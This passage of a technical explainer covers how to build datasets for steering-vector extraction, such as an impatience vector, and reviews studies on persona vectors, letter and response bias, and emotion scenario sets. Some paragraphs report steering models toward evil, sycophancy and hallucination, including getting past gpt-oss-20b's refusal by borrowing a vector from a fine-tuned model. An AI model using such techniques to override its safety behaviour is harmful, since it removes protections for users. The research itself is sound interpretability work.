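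Later studies measured the size of these effects. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports raising the hallucination score of Qwen3-8B by 38.6 points out of 100 at the strongest setting, and the sycophancy score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 32.7. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports raising the evil score of the open model OLMo-3-7B by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5. The two studies used different judges, models and steering strengths, so their figures can't be used to rank the traits.

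### 240 traits and the assistant's usual manner

Because a language model writes the prompts, researchers can run the procedure on long lists of traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 240 traits in three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. Their published template for generating the prompts requires that the questions not openly ask for the trait and that the negative instruction tell the model to do the opposite.

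The second requirement makes the negative side of an impatience dataset actively patient, so the vector also captures warmth. The template's example pair, for the trait "impolite", also has an unintended difference, because only the negative instruction invites opinions. The positive instruction tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, while the negative one tells it to be polite "even when expressing your true opinion".

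Lu and colleagues then looked for the main dimension along which the 240 vectors differ. One end had traits people expect of an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and the other end had flippant, mercurial and bitter. In Llama 3.3 70B, "patient" was one of the five traits whose vectors most resembled the model's ordinary replies. A model told to be impatient therefore probably has to make two changes at once, showing impatience and giving up its usual manner.

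### What 53 traits showed about two models

Zeng and colleagues used the procedure to find out which traits a model already shows and which ones steering can bring out. They wrote 40 elicitation questions for each of 53 traits and tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait *natural* if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait that started below 70 was *steerable* if steering added at least 10 points and *intractable* if it added fewer. Traits for which the procedure gave no usable vector also counted as intractable.

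| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with evil counted separately |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

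By default, both models expressed all nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, and the caring traits of a teacher, including patience and gentleness. Most of the traits that they suppressed but steering could bring out were exaggerated or unwelcome. Steering increased exaggeration the most in both models, and impoliteness the second most in Qwen3-8B, by 40.8 points. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked each of the 17 therapist traits as desirable or undesirable, and the models' defaults matched 16 of these judgments.

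Evil was the clearest case of resistance. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil replies when the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to put finishing a task above honesty and consent. Adding this vector to the original model raised its evil score to 61.6 at the best layer. The standard deviation was 44, close to the largest possible for that average, so most replies must have scored near 0 or near 100. The original model could evidently be steered toward evil even though the standard procedure had failed to find a vector for it, so the label "intractable" partly reflects the limits of the procedure.

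Gpt-oss-20b also served as the judge, so it scored its own replies. The team didn't test random vectors of the same size, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

For the spreadsheet assistant, the audit suggests that impatience is suppressed but available. Its description of "patient" puts impatience at the low end of the scale, and both models start near the high end. Qwen3-8B can produce impolite replies, and probably impatient ones too. Builders can check this with a small test before extracting anything. Zeng and colleagues found that unsteered replies to 20 to 40 questions, plus whether the model refuses the instruction, predicted the full label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

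### Changing the prompt writer or the kind of text

The vector could depend on how the model that writes the prompts interprets the trait. *PERSONA* tested this by changing the writer and using the resulting vectors to steer the same model, Llama-3-8B. The steered model scored 9.60 on a personality benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the writer, and 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93 with progressively smaller Qwen2.5 models. Simply prompting Llama-3-8B to have the personality gave 8.39, so even the smallest writer produced useful vectors.

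This tests steering performance. It doesn't establish that the writers' vectors point the same way, since Braun's vectors steered about equally well despite pointing in different directions. A flaw in the procedure itself, such as asking for the opposite trait instead of a neutral reply, would affect every writer's vectors.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues made a bigger change because they wanted vectors from *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or act as an assistant. A system prompt has little effect on such a model, so they replaced it with a description of a character called Alex. They also turned each question into the start of a sentence for the model to continue, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They used 20 situations and five descriptions per side, and kept only continuations that scored at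 least 50 for both the trait and coherence.

They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and vectors from the base model also steered the finished assistant. For evil, they also tried dialogues and short stories. The vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories had cosines below 0.5 with one another. By contrast, when they replaced the judge that filters the replies, the old and new vectors for each trait had cosines of at least 0.93.

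A simple model helps to interpret the low figure. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $f_i$ that belongs to one kind of text, that all these parts are perpendicular, and that the $f_i$ have equal size $|f|$. The cosine between any two of the vectors is then

$$\frac{|s|^2}{|s|^2+|f|^2}$$

A value below 0.5 means the part specific to the kind of text is larger than the shared part. The shared part still has a large effect. The vector from stories raised evil in dialogues by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 from the dialogue vector itself. Of the nine pairings of source and test text, only the dialogue vector's effect on stories (3.7 points) was too small to distinguish from chance. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. For example, cruelty for its own sake became very rare with the dialogue vector. An impatience vector taken from one kind of text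 may likewise favour one style of impatience.

### One pair of instructions for impatience

The instructions themselves are where most of the avoidable confounds come in. Here is an invented pair of system prompts, written the way that a person or a model might write them on a first attempt. The positive one is:

> You are an impatient assistant. You are sick of users who can't keep up. Give short, sharp answers and make it obvious that they are wasting your time.

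And the negative one is:

> You are a patient assistant. Take all the time the user needs. Explain every step, reassure them, and never make them feel slow.

Both seem reasonable on a quick reading, but they differ in at least nine ways besides impatience:

| Unintended difference | Impatient prompt | Patient prompt | What it may add to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | "short" | "every step" | Brevity and fewer instructions |
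| Warmth | Not mentioned | "reassure them" | Lack of warmth |
| Bluntness | "sharp" | Not mentioned | A neighbour that the specification excludes |
| Contempt | "wasting your time" | Not mentioned | Hostility |
| Claimed emotion | "sick of" | None | Talk about the assistant's own feelings |
| Picture of the user | Can't keep up | Needs time | A belief that the user is incompetent |
| Object | Users in general | This user | A bad temper in place of an attitude to one person |
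| Display | "make it obvious" | Nothing similar | Exaggeration |
| Usual manner | Departs from it | Close to it | Playing a part |

The first prompt is also slightly longer than the second (28 words versus 23), and only the second contains "never". These differences probably do less harm, because researchers average over the reply but not the prompt.

A published pair has similar problems. In the "impolite" pair of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the positive Alex has "zero patience for social niceties" and thinks that softening a remark insults the listener's intelligence. The negative Alex is warm, patient and attentive to people's feelings. The first Alex is impatient with pleasantries, not with people, and he has a view about honesty that the second lacks. One of their questions is what Alex would do if someone who didn't understand something basic asked him to explain it again. This is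 almost the same as the spreadsheet case, but the direction from this pair would mix impatience with candour and coldness.

The invented pair improves a good deal if both prompts share everything except the attitude:

> You are the assistant in a help chat. The user has asked this question before. Answer it correctly in about 40 words, in a way that shows you mind being asked again.

The negative version would say "do not mind". The two versions would then match in length, in how they portray the user and in the object, and the contempt and most of the exaggeration would be gone. Two differences would remain. First, a model told to show that it doesn't mind will probably write "No trouble at all", which is warm, so a third version could ask it to give no sign either way. Second, only the positive version requires a manner the assistant doesn't normally have. Rewording can't remove this difference,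 because the model is patient by default.

### Role-play, obedience and caricature

The last difference leads to the main objection to the method. The model plays an unusual part on one side of the comparison and more or less itself on the other, so the vector might represent role-play in general, obedience to a strange instruction, or a caricature of the trait.

The equation from the first section can be adapted to separate these possibilities. Suppose that the averaged activation of an instructed reply is

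$$h = y\,a + b + r\,p + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ and $a$ stand for impatience as before, $b$ is what following any instruction adds, $r$ is how far the reply departs from the model's usual manner, and $p$ is the vector for such a departure. Both sides contain $b$, so it cancels. The departure doesn't cancel unless both sides depart equally:

$$d = a + (\bar{r}^{+} - \bar{r}^{-})\,p$$

Suppose $a$ and $p$ are perpendicular and have size 1, with $r = 1$ for impatient replies and $r = 0$ for patient ones. The cosine between $d$ and $a$ is then $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Now suppose researchers build a sarcasm vector in the same way, and the true sarcasm vector is perpendicular to both $a$ and $p$. Because both measured vectors contain $p$, their cosine would be 0.5 even though the two attitudes are unrelated.

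Real vectors show signs of such a shared part. The main difference among the 240 trait vectors ran from assistant-like traits to flippant and bitter ones, as this account would predict. *PERSONA* reports that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar and suggests this is because texts often mention the two together. But both traits are also far from the unsteered model's usual manner, with scores of 13.0 and 2.8 out of 100, so the vectors could be similar because both move the model away from that manner.

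Researchers instruct the model on both sides of the contrast, which removes $b$ if the two instructions are equally demanding. But this does little about $r$, as Sun and Zhang found in their altruism experiment. Replies to selfish instructions and replies with no instruction had largely similar ratings and projections onto the vector. The selfish instruction hardly changed anything, so the contrast was roughly between acting generous and not acting. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be selfish by default or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

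A second defence is that the activations come from the reply, not the instruction. This keeps the words of the prompt out of the average, but a model computes each token of its reply from everything before it, including the system prompt. Better evidence on obedience comes from base models. Lu and colleagues fed the replies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B to its base version and extracted vectors for characters such as "consultant" and "ghost". The average activations for each character had a cosine above 0.99 between the two versions. Some of that agreement must come from what all the averages share, but the three main directions of variation, which exclude the shared average, still had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered a finished assistant with vectors from a model that had never learned to follow instructions. Trained obedience is therefore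 not necessary, although role-play could be, since their base model was writing about a fictional character.

Their control vectors also don't show whether the real vectors capture the trait or just role-play. Random vectors, and vectors from replies with shuffled labels, had almost no effect on the trait scores, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the same effect. But shuffling the labels mixes acted replies with ordinary ones as well as evil replies with harmless ones, so it removes role-play and the trait together.

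The strongest defence is that the vectors also work on text that nobody produced to show the trait. Chen and colleagues applied theirs to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million real conversations, and estimated how much training on each sample would raise a trait. They then trained models on the samples with the highest estimates, the lowest estimates, and a random selection. Anthropic reports that the samples with high estimates raised the trait compared with random ones, and that those with low estimates usually reduced it. The pattern held even after a judge had removed samples that openly showed the trait. A vector that captured only role-play or the wording of an instruction would be unlikely to predict these results.

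The sycophancy vector could still contain some role-play. Some of the samples that activated it were requests for romantic or sexual role-play. Perhaps the model was being sycophantic by going along with them, or perhaps the vector responds partly to role-play itself. The training results can't distinguish between these explanations, because training a model to indulge such requests might itself make it more sycophantic.

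A more serious concern is that instructed replies may caricature the attitude. Instructions tend to name the trait plainly, and keeping only high-scoring replies favours those that overdo it. When Sun and Zhang steered a model strongly towards altruism, its language became grandiose. In a game where the model had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation, the judge's altruism rating tripled while the amount offered rose by only half. In other games, steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but choose less forgiving moves. An attitude dataset is about what replies express, so a gap between words and actions doesn't invalidate it. But a vector derived from theatrical impatience could miss the mild kind that real users would encounter.

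On balance, the evidence counts against obedience as the explanation and shows that the vectors contain more than role-play, but it doesn't show how much role-play they contain. Builders of an impatience dataset can estimate this by putting each reply after the user's question without the system prompt, recording the activations again, and measuring how much the vector's direction changes. They can also have the assistant play a role in the negative examples, for instance by telling it to show that the repeated question amuses it. If the negative examples include several such roles, the departure from the assistant's usual manner roughly cancels out and no single alternative attitude dominates.

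The most demanding test uses impatience that the model showed without being instructed to, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply to the user who kept rejecting its answers about the "De Monsa rule". A good vector should score such replies higher than patient replies of the same length to the same user. If it gives high scores only to explicit statements like "you are wasting my time", it has captured the exaggerated impatience that the model acts out when instructed.

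## Forced-choice questions and their response biases

Most of the confounds in instructed replies arise because the model writes two different texts, one impatient and one patient. Forced-choice questions avoid this by fixing the text in advance. An impatience item might read:

> A user asks for the third time how to undo a change. Which reply do you send?
>
> (A) Ctrl+Z, as I've now told you twice.
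>
> (B) Ctrl+Z, which also works for most other changes.

Researchers make two copies of this prompt and add the answer "A" to one and "B" to the other. They run the model on both, store the activation at the letter, and subtract the patient copy's activation from the impatient one's. Averaging these differences over all items gives the difference of means. Panickssery and colleagues used this format for contrastive activation addition, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied it to 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). The options are statements in some of these datasets and "Yes" and "No" in others.

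The two copies are identical except for the last token, so they can't differ in length, topic or how they portray the user. Scoring is also automatic, which avoids the biases of a judge. Before picking its next token, a model gives each candidate a raw score called a *logit*. Tan and colleagues measure the model's leaning as the logit of the matching letter minus the logit of the other letter.

But a reply of "A" expresses no impatience, so it would score 0 under the earlier rubric. Both copies contain the impatient sentence, and they differ only in whether the answer endorses it. The resulting vector might therefore represent choosing an impatient reply, which may or may not resemble what the model computes when it writes one.

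### Letter bias and how swapping cancels it

Many models favour a letter or a position regardless of the option's content. The table below illustrates this with four invented items and a model whose logits are biased towards A by 2 points. The second column gives the model's real preference on each item, where a positive number means it prefers the impatient reply. The other columns give what researchers would measure.

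| The user | Real leaning | Measured when the impatient reply is A | Measured when the impatient reply is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a question | −1.5 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Rambles | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Can't decide | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Answers late | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Average | −1.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

If the impatient reply is always A, the model picks it on three items out of four and looks impatient, although on average it leans towards patience. If researchers swap the options on any two of the items, the 2-point bias raises two scores and lowers the other two, so it cancels out and the average is −1.0. They can also ask every item in both orders. The average of an item's two measurements is then the model's leaning on that item, and half the difference between them is the bias. Counting choices works less well than averaging logits. Over both orders, the model picks the impatient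 reply 3 times out of 8, although it leans that way on only one item in four.

The same cancellation works for activations. If impatience adds the vector $a$, and the letters A and B add $c$ and $-c$, then an item with the impatient reply at A contributes $a + 2c$ to the difference of means, and a swapped item contributes $a - 2c$. Suppose $a$ has length 1 and $c$ has length 3 and is perpendicular to $a$. With no swaps, the cosine between the measured vector and $a$ is $1/\sqrt{1+6^2} \approx 0.16$. Swapping one of the four items raises it to 0.32, and swapping two raises it to 1.

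Balancing the letters exactly is better than assigning them by coin toss, and it takes no extra effort. Four tosses give an even split only three times in eight. With 500 items, the typical imbalance would still leave an unwanted part of size 0.27 in this example.

Swapping the options cancels biases towards both the letter A and the first position, because A is also the option that comes first. Yes/no questions have no lettered options to swap, so researchers have to reword half of them to make "No" the impatient answer. People tend to agree in surveys, but models may lean either way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish and found a bias towards "no", whether or not "no" meant disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes"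 and others strongly towards "no", and that current reasoning models still do this. A correction estimated on one model may therefore make another model's scores less accurate.

Researchers can also repair an unbalanced dataset by discarding items. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked for a direction that represents giving in to a misleading hint. Some answer letters were hinted more often than others, so the direction might have represented predicting those letters instead. The researchers cut every letter group to the size of the smallest, recomputed the direction and repeated their test on held-out datasets. The results changed little in all five model families, so the direction mainly tracked the effect of the hint. The researchers couldn't balance some sources, mostly TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions),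 because the letters were too uneven.

### A letter bias that balancing leaves in place

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters and still found a letter bias in how well steering worked. They steered two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting logit differences. A steeper slope means the vector has more effect. In many datasets the slope depended on which letter stood for the matching answer. Steering worked better towards B in a dataset about accepting correction and better towards A in one about self-awareness. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it generally worked better towards "Yes". In several datasets these differences explained much of the variation in steering effects between questions.

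This can happen because balancing removes the letter from the average vector but doesn't make the model respond to that vector equally in both layouts. Suppose that adding the impatience vector raises the impatient reply's logit by 3 when it is A and lowers it by 1 when it is B. The average effect is +1, even though the vector makes the impatient reply less likely on half the items. Tan and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't fix this either. It corrects the model's initial bias toward a letter, but the problem is how far steering moves the model from that starting point. Reporting results separately for each letter at least makes the problem visible.

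### When one label always marks success

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) uses a task in which a model is given a statement and a possible conclusion and must answer "entailment" or "contradiction". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, answered "entailment" almost every time. It was nearly perfect when that answer was correct, but it recognised none of 4,957 contradictions, such as concluding from "Alice is married to Bob" that Alice is married to Alice.

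Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from contradiction items by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Every correct answer ended in the word "contradiction" and every wrong one in "entailment", so the vector could represent either better reasoning or just the word "contradiction". When they applied it only to the kinds of question that the model got wrong, accuracy rose to 100%, which fits both explanations.

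Their *cross-rule transfer* test distinguishes better reasoning from a bias towards one label. They applied the same vector to kinds of question that the model already answered well and where the correct answer was "entailment". Better reasoning should not lower accuracy on these, but accuracy on 500 questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and all 298 errors were "contradiction". Two further tests support the label-bias explanation. Adding a fixed number to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tasks. The vector also had its full effect when they added it only at the final label, but no effect when they added it only while the model was reasoning.

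The study's main test rests on one model with a billion parameters, because the Qwen model it also tried was too inaccurate on the easy questions to qualify. Some of the "contradictions" are debatable. For example, Alice can be next to Bob, Bob next to Charlie, and Alice next to Charlie if the three stand in a circle. The paper is also inconsistent about weaker steering. Its text says that no strength fixes the failures without damaging the correct answers, but its table lists perfect accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, with a drop only at the chosen strength of 1.5. Accuracy clearly collapses at 1.5, but weaker steering may have done less damage.

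If "Yes" is always the impatient answer in an impatience dataset, a steering vector built from it may make the model more likely to say "Yes" whatever the question. The dataset's builders could check for this by applying the vector while the model answers factual questions whose correct answer is "No", such as whether Ctrl+Z prints a document. If the model starts to answer "Yes", the vector is promoting the word itself.

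*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations, and had to rule out that the injection simply makes them say "yes". The injection mostly did not have this effect on unrelated questions, where the largest effect in the Llama model was an 11.2% rate of "yes" to whether snakes have eyelids. The rate was far higher on absurd questions closer to the subject of the experiment. The impatience controls should therefore include questions about users and patience whose correct answer is "no", as well as questions about keyboard shortcuts.

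### Response bias across 56 models

Response bias can also look like a stable character. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave psychological tests to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and 10 proprietary. One test was a 300-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, for which they also had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 tests measured risk preference, with methods including questionnaires and choices between lotteries labelled A and B, and for these they had answers from 1,507 people. In the main condition, they presented each item in a new chat, and the model could give only one of the permitted answers.

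The method depends on items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates high neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues model the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. Let $F_i$ be the respondent's average answer to ordinary items and $R_i$ the average answer to reversed ones. The trait pushes these averages apart and the bias moves them together, so the estimates are

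$$\hat\theta_i = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i - R_i), \qquad \hat b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(F_i + R_i) - m$$

A model that averages 4 out of 5 on both kinds of item has a trait estimate of 3, which is neutral, and a bias of 1. The calculation is the same as when each impatience item is asked in both orders.

Meyer and colleagues correlate $F_i$ with $R_i$ across respondents to compare the influence of the trait with that of bias. The correlation $\rho$ is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic differences. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%, respectively. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16% in people and 81 to 90% in models.

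These percentages describe differences between models, not the makeup of any one answer. They are also ratios, so even a moderate bias would produce high percentages if the models' traits barely differed. Five models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74, which implies shares of roughly 78 to 87%. The proprietary models were also biased, but less so than the open ones.

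Response bias also made tests look more reliable than they were. Researchers often judge a test's reliability by how well its items agree with one another, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. When all or nearly all items were scored in the same direction, alpha for the models reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced tests, agreement between items fell to about zero. Across the 29 measures, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency, against −0.41 for people. If the impatient reply were always A, an impatience questionnaire could therefore appear to rank models consistently by impatience when it was ranking them only by their preference for A. A direction computed within one model from balanced items is less affected, because a constant bias cancels out.

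### Writing two tempting options

Balancing the answer letters doesn't help if one option is so unattractive that the model never picks it. Assistants will usually reject an openly rude reply, and being tested may strengthen this tendency. Contreras cites earlier research in which models' questionnaire answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items.

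Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, tried to write equally sensible options. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as tidiness, yielding to pressure and acting rashly when upset. Each option states an action and a reason that makes it appealing. In one scenario, thirty spice jars are jumbled in a cupboard. One option is to leave them as they are because the most-used jars drift to the front, and the other is to sort them alphabetically so that each has a fixed place.

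The instructions to Claude require both options to be competent and tempting. They forbid trait names, compromises, and contrasts between careful and careless people. The reasons must express a preference ("I'm drawn to...") and can't be mainly about saving time or effort, unless that is the pattern under study. Most of the pattern descriptions also list similar motives to avoid. Automatic checks reject items that break the format or leak a label, and people then remove or revise items whose options express something other than the intended pattern.

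These rules are harder to follow for impatience than for tidiness. The impatient option could read, "I'd mention that this is the third time, because I like users to notice when they're going in circles." That reason is respectable, but it presents the repetition as useful information rather than a burden, so the option no longer meets the specification. Adding "and I'm tired of it" restores the impatience but makes the option unattractive again. When assistants are trained to avoid an attitude, builders may have to accept that the model rarely picks the matching option and rely on logit differences, which can vary even if the model always makes the same choice.

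Liu and colleagues also left out the simplest safeguard, which is to vary the order of the options. The riskier or looser option is always A and the more controlled one is always B. Across seven models, only 21.3% of unsteered choices were A. This could reflect a preference for control, A options that were less appealing than intended, or a bias towards answering B.

Profiles from random halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93 on average, but a preference for one letter could also produce stable profiles. Seven of the 20 patterns count B as the high answer and 13 count A, so a model that always answered B would score 100% on seven patterns and 0% on the rest every time. The fixed letters also make the steering results harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a pattern's own vector changed the rate of A answers by 77.9 points on average, and nearly perpendicular vectors for other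 patterns still changed it by 42.8 points. Those vectors may have encouraged risk in general or just the letter A.

### Whether choices predict what a model writes

In the same study, models' choices in scenarios differed from their questionnaire answers on the same traits by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset. Models often reported this tendency more than they chose it. This is a reason to distrust models' self-descriptions, but both formats were closed, so the result doesn't establish that scenario choices predict behaviour when models aren't given options.

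The explanations that models gave for their choices are more informative than the choices themselves. Liu and colleagues call a binary choice "a coarse readout", and their steered examples show why. In one, the model said it would give a professor honest feedback and then wrote "You're the best professor in the world." Its choice would still be counted as sincere. In another, two vectors led the model to stop a tedious job with the shelves half finished, but it gave a different reason with each. With one vector, it said that the remaining effort was out of proportion to the benefit, and with the other, that family and friends could put up with the imperfections. Steering can also change the model's reason without changing the letter it picks, and a count of choices would then show no effect.

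These examples come from steered models, so they show that a model's choices can differ from its prose, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Even without steering, the setting affects a model's choices. A model's profile when it chose for itself correlated at only about 0.63 with its profile when it carried out a task, although both profiles came from lettered choices.

Builders of an impatience dataset can test whether the model's forced choices match what it writes freely. They can give it the same scenarios without any options, have a judge score several replies to each for impatience, and correlate those scores with the logit differences from the balanced questions. If the scenarios with the strongest leaning towards impatient options also produce the most impatient replies, the forced-choice questions are a reasonable substitute for free replies, which take more work to collect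 and score. If the free replies are all patient, the questions have measured only which sentence the model would endorse, and the builders need scenarios that lead it to write impatiently without being shown options.

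## Stories and scenarios that evoke the attitude without naming it

To evoke impatience without naming it, a scenario describes a situation that would make many people impatient. Researchers can put a fictional character in the situation and record a model's activations on the story, or they can put the assistant in the situation and record its reply. If the situation alone produces the impatience, the model isn't following an instruction to be impatient or choosing from a list of answers. Three recent scenario sets only partly achieve this, because each procedure still includes a prompt that names the emotion.

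### Stories about characters

Sofroniew and colleagues built the largest of the three. They used 171 emotion words, including "impatient", "patient", "exasperated" and "bored", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of word and topic, making 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.

The prompt contains a topic and instructions to write several stories at once about a character who is feeling the emotion, with varied phrasing and a mix of first and third person. The stories cannot use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so they have to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings. In one story for "angry", a tree has crashed through the narrator's roof after a neighbour ignored repeated requests, "three times—three times—to trim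 that tree". The same story would also fit "exasperated" quite well, which shows how much similar emotions can overlap.

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar h_k$$

Here $\bar h_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$. Every emotion has the same 100 topics, so the effect of topic cancels, and so does anything common to all short stories.

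But the baseline is the average emotion rather than a neutral state. Roughly 100 of the 171 words are unpleasant and about 50 are pleasant, so the baseline is probably somewhat unpleasant too. Suppose impatience scores −0.5 on a scale from unpleasant (−1) to pleasant (+1), and the average of the list scores −0.2. The impatience vector then keeps only −0.3, whereas a comparison with neutral stories would keep the full −0.5. A vector built this way should be good at separating impatience from other emotions, but it may be less good at separating an impatient reply from a plain one, which is the comparison that matters for the spreadsheet assistant.

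Sofroniew and colleagues checked ten randomly chosen stories for each of 30 emotions. These 300 stories were about 0.15% of the set, and the other 141 emotions went unchecked. They report that the check confirmed the intended content but give no failure rate. Ten stories are also too few to judge any single emotion reliably. If 26% of the impatience stories failed to convey impatience, a reader would still find no failures among ten about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 5% by the same standard, someone would have to read 59 stories without finding a bad one. That takes an hour or two, which is manageable if the whole study is about one attitude.

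### One situation with three outcomes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, kept each situation fixed and varied its outcome. Their dataset is called SEV, for "Scenario–Event with Valence", where valence means how pleasant or unpleasant something is. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 neutral first-person sentences for each of eight areas of life, such as work, health and travel. It then wrote a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each sentence, giving 480 descriptions. The three outcomes had to involve the same people, differ in length by no more than about 20%, and contain no explicit emotion words.

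In the example from their prompt, the narrator submits a weekly report. The manager either praises it and invites the narrator to present it, notes the milestones and postpones discussion, or asks for the report to be redone. An impatience version could start with "A user asked me how to undo a change." The user then either tries the shortcut successfully, saves the answer for later, or asks the same question again without trying the shortcut.

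Wang and colleagues used the outcomes only as varied background, though they could show what a situation evokes by itself. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, was told to "Always reply in anger", or in one of five other emotions, regardless of the outcome. In one case, it had to reply angrily to news that a brainstorming session had led to a successful product launch.

To get a vector for each emotion, Wang and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the average over the six versions of the same event. Those six prompts differ only in the emotion word, so the vectors could largely represent that word. A simple classifier could separate the emotions perfectly at the first layer, where the model has hardly begun to process the situation. Steering with the vectors, without the emotion instruction, still produced the intended emotion in 91% of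 replies to new situations. But when they repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, steering succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise and less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. They suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Steering toward impatience might fail for the same reason.

Builders who want to use the outcomes as scenarios can drop the instruction and compare the model's replies to bad outcomes with its replies to plain ones. Any difference would then come from the events.

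### Scenarios that allow a calm or an emotional answer

The third set puts the model itself in the situation and asks for its reaction. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, built it in four steps:

1. They took short seeds from Social Chemistry, NormBank and Social IQa, three existing collections of social situations and norms. The seeds covered work, close relationships, public life and personal feelings.
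2. A language model expanded each seed into a full scenario with a question and a target emotion. The scenario had to support the emotion without naming it, and it had to allow both a neutral and an emotional answer.
3. People removed scenarios that were unclear, implausible or gave the emotion away.
4. They kept 160 scenarios for each of eight emotions, 1,280 in all, and used half for extracting vectors and half for evaluating them.

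In one scenario meant to evoke anger, a partner has spent much of the couple's emergency fund without discussing it, and the two argue at the dinner table. The word "angry" never appears, but the scenario describes an atmosphere "thick with unspoken words" and a conversation of rising intensity, followed by the question "Facing this situation, how do you feel inside?" A model could infer the expected answer from the style alone, and the question explicitly asks for a feeling. To evoke impatience, the prompt should give the assistant an ordinary request, because a question about its feelings would produce a description of impatience instead of an impatient reply.

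Yong and colleagues also used instructions for both sides of the comparison. One prompt asked the model for factual, emotionless statements, and the other asked it to express the named emotion "vividly", with figurative language. They kept only the pairs that a judge scored highly. These instructions reintroduce the caricature that scenarios could have avoided.

The scenarios may evoke the emotion without the instruction. Without steering, replies to the evaluation scenarios already scored about 70 out of 100 for the target emotion, averaged over all eight emotions, in each of the three models tested. Disgust had the lowest averages, at 51 to 56. Yong and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for replies to scenarios meant for a different emotion, so it's unclear how much of the 70 comes from the situation. Still, builders could try comparing uninstructed replies to these scenarios with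 uninstructed replies to neutral ones.

Their formula for the vector has a problem that anyone reusing the set should know about. Suppose the difference between the emotional and the neutral reply in scenario $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = s_t\,a + n_t$$

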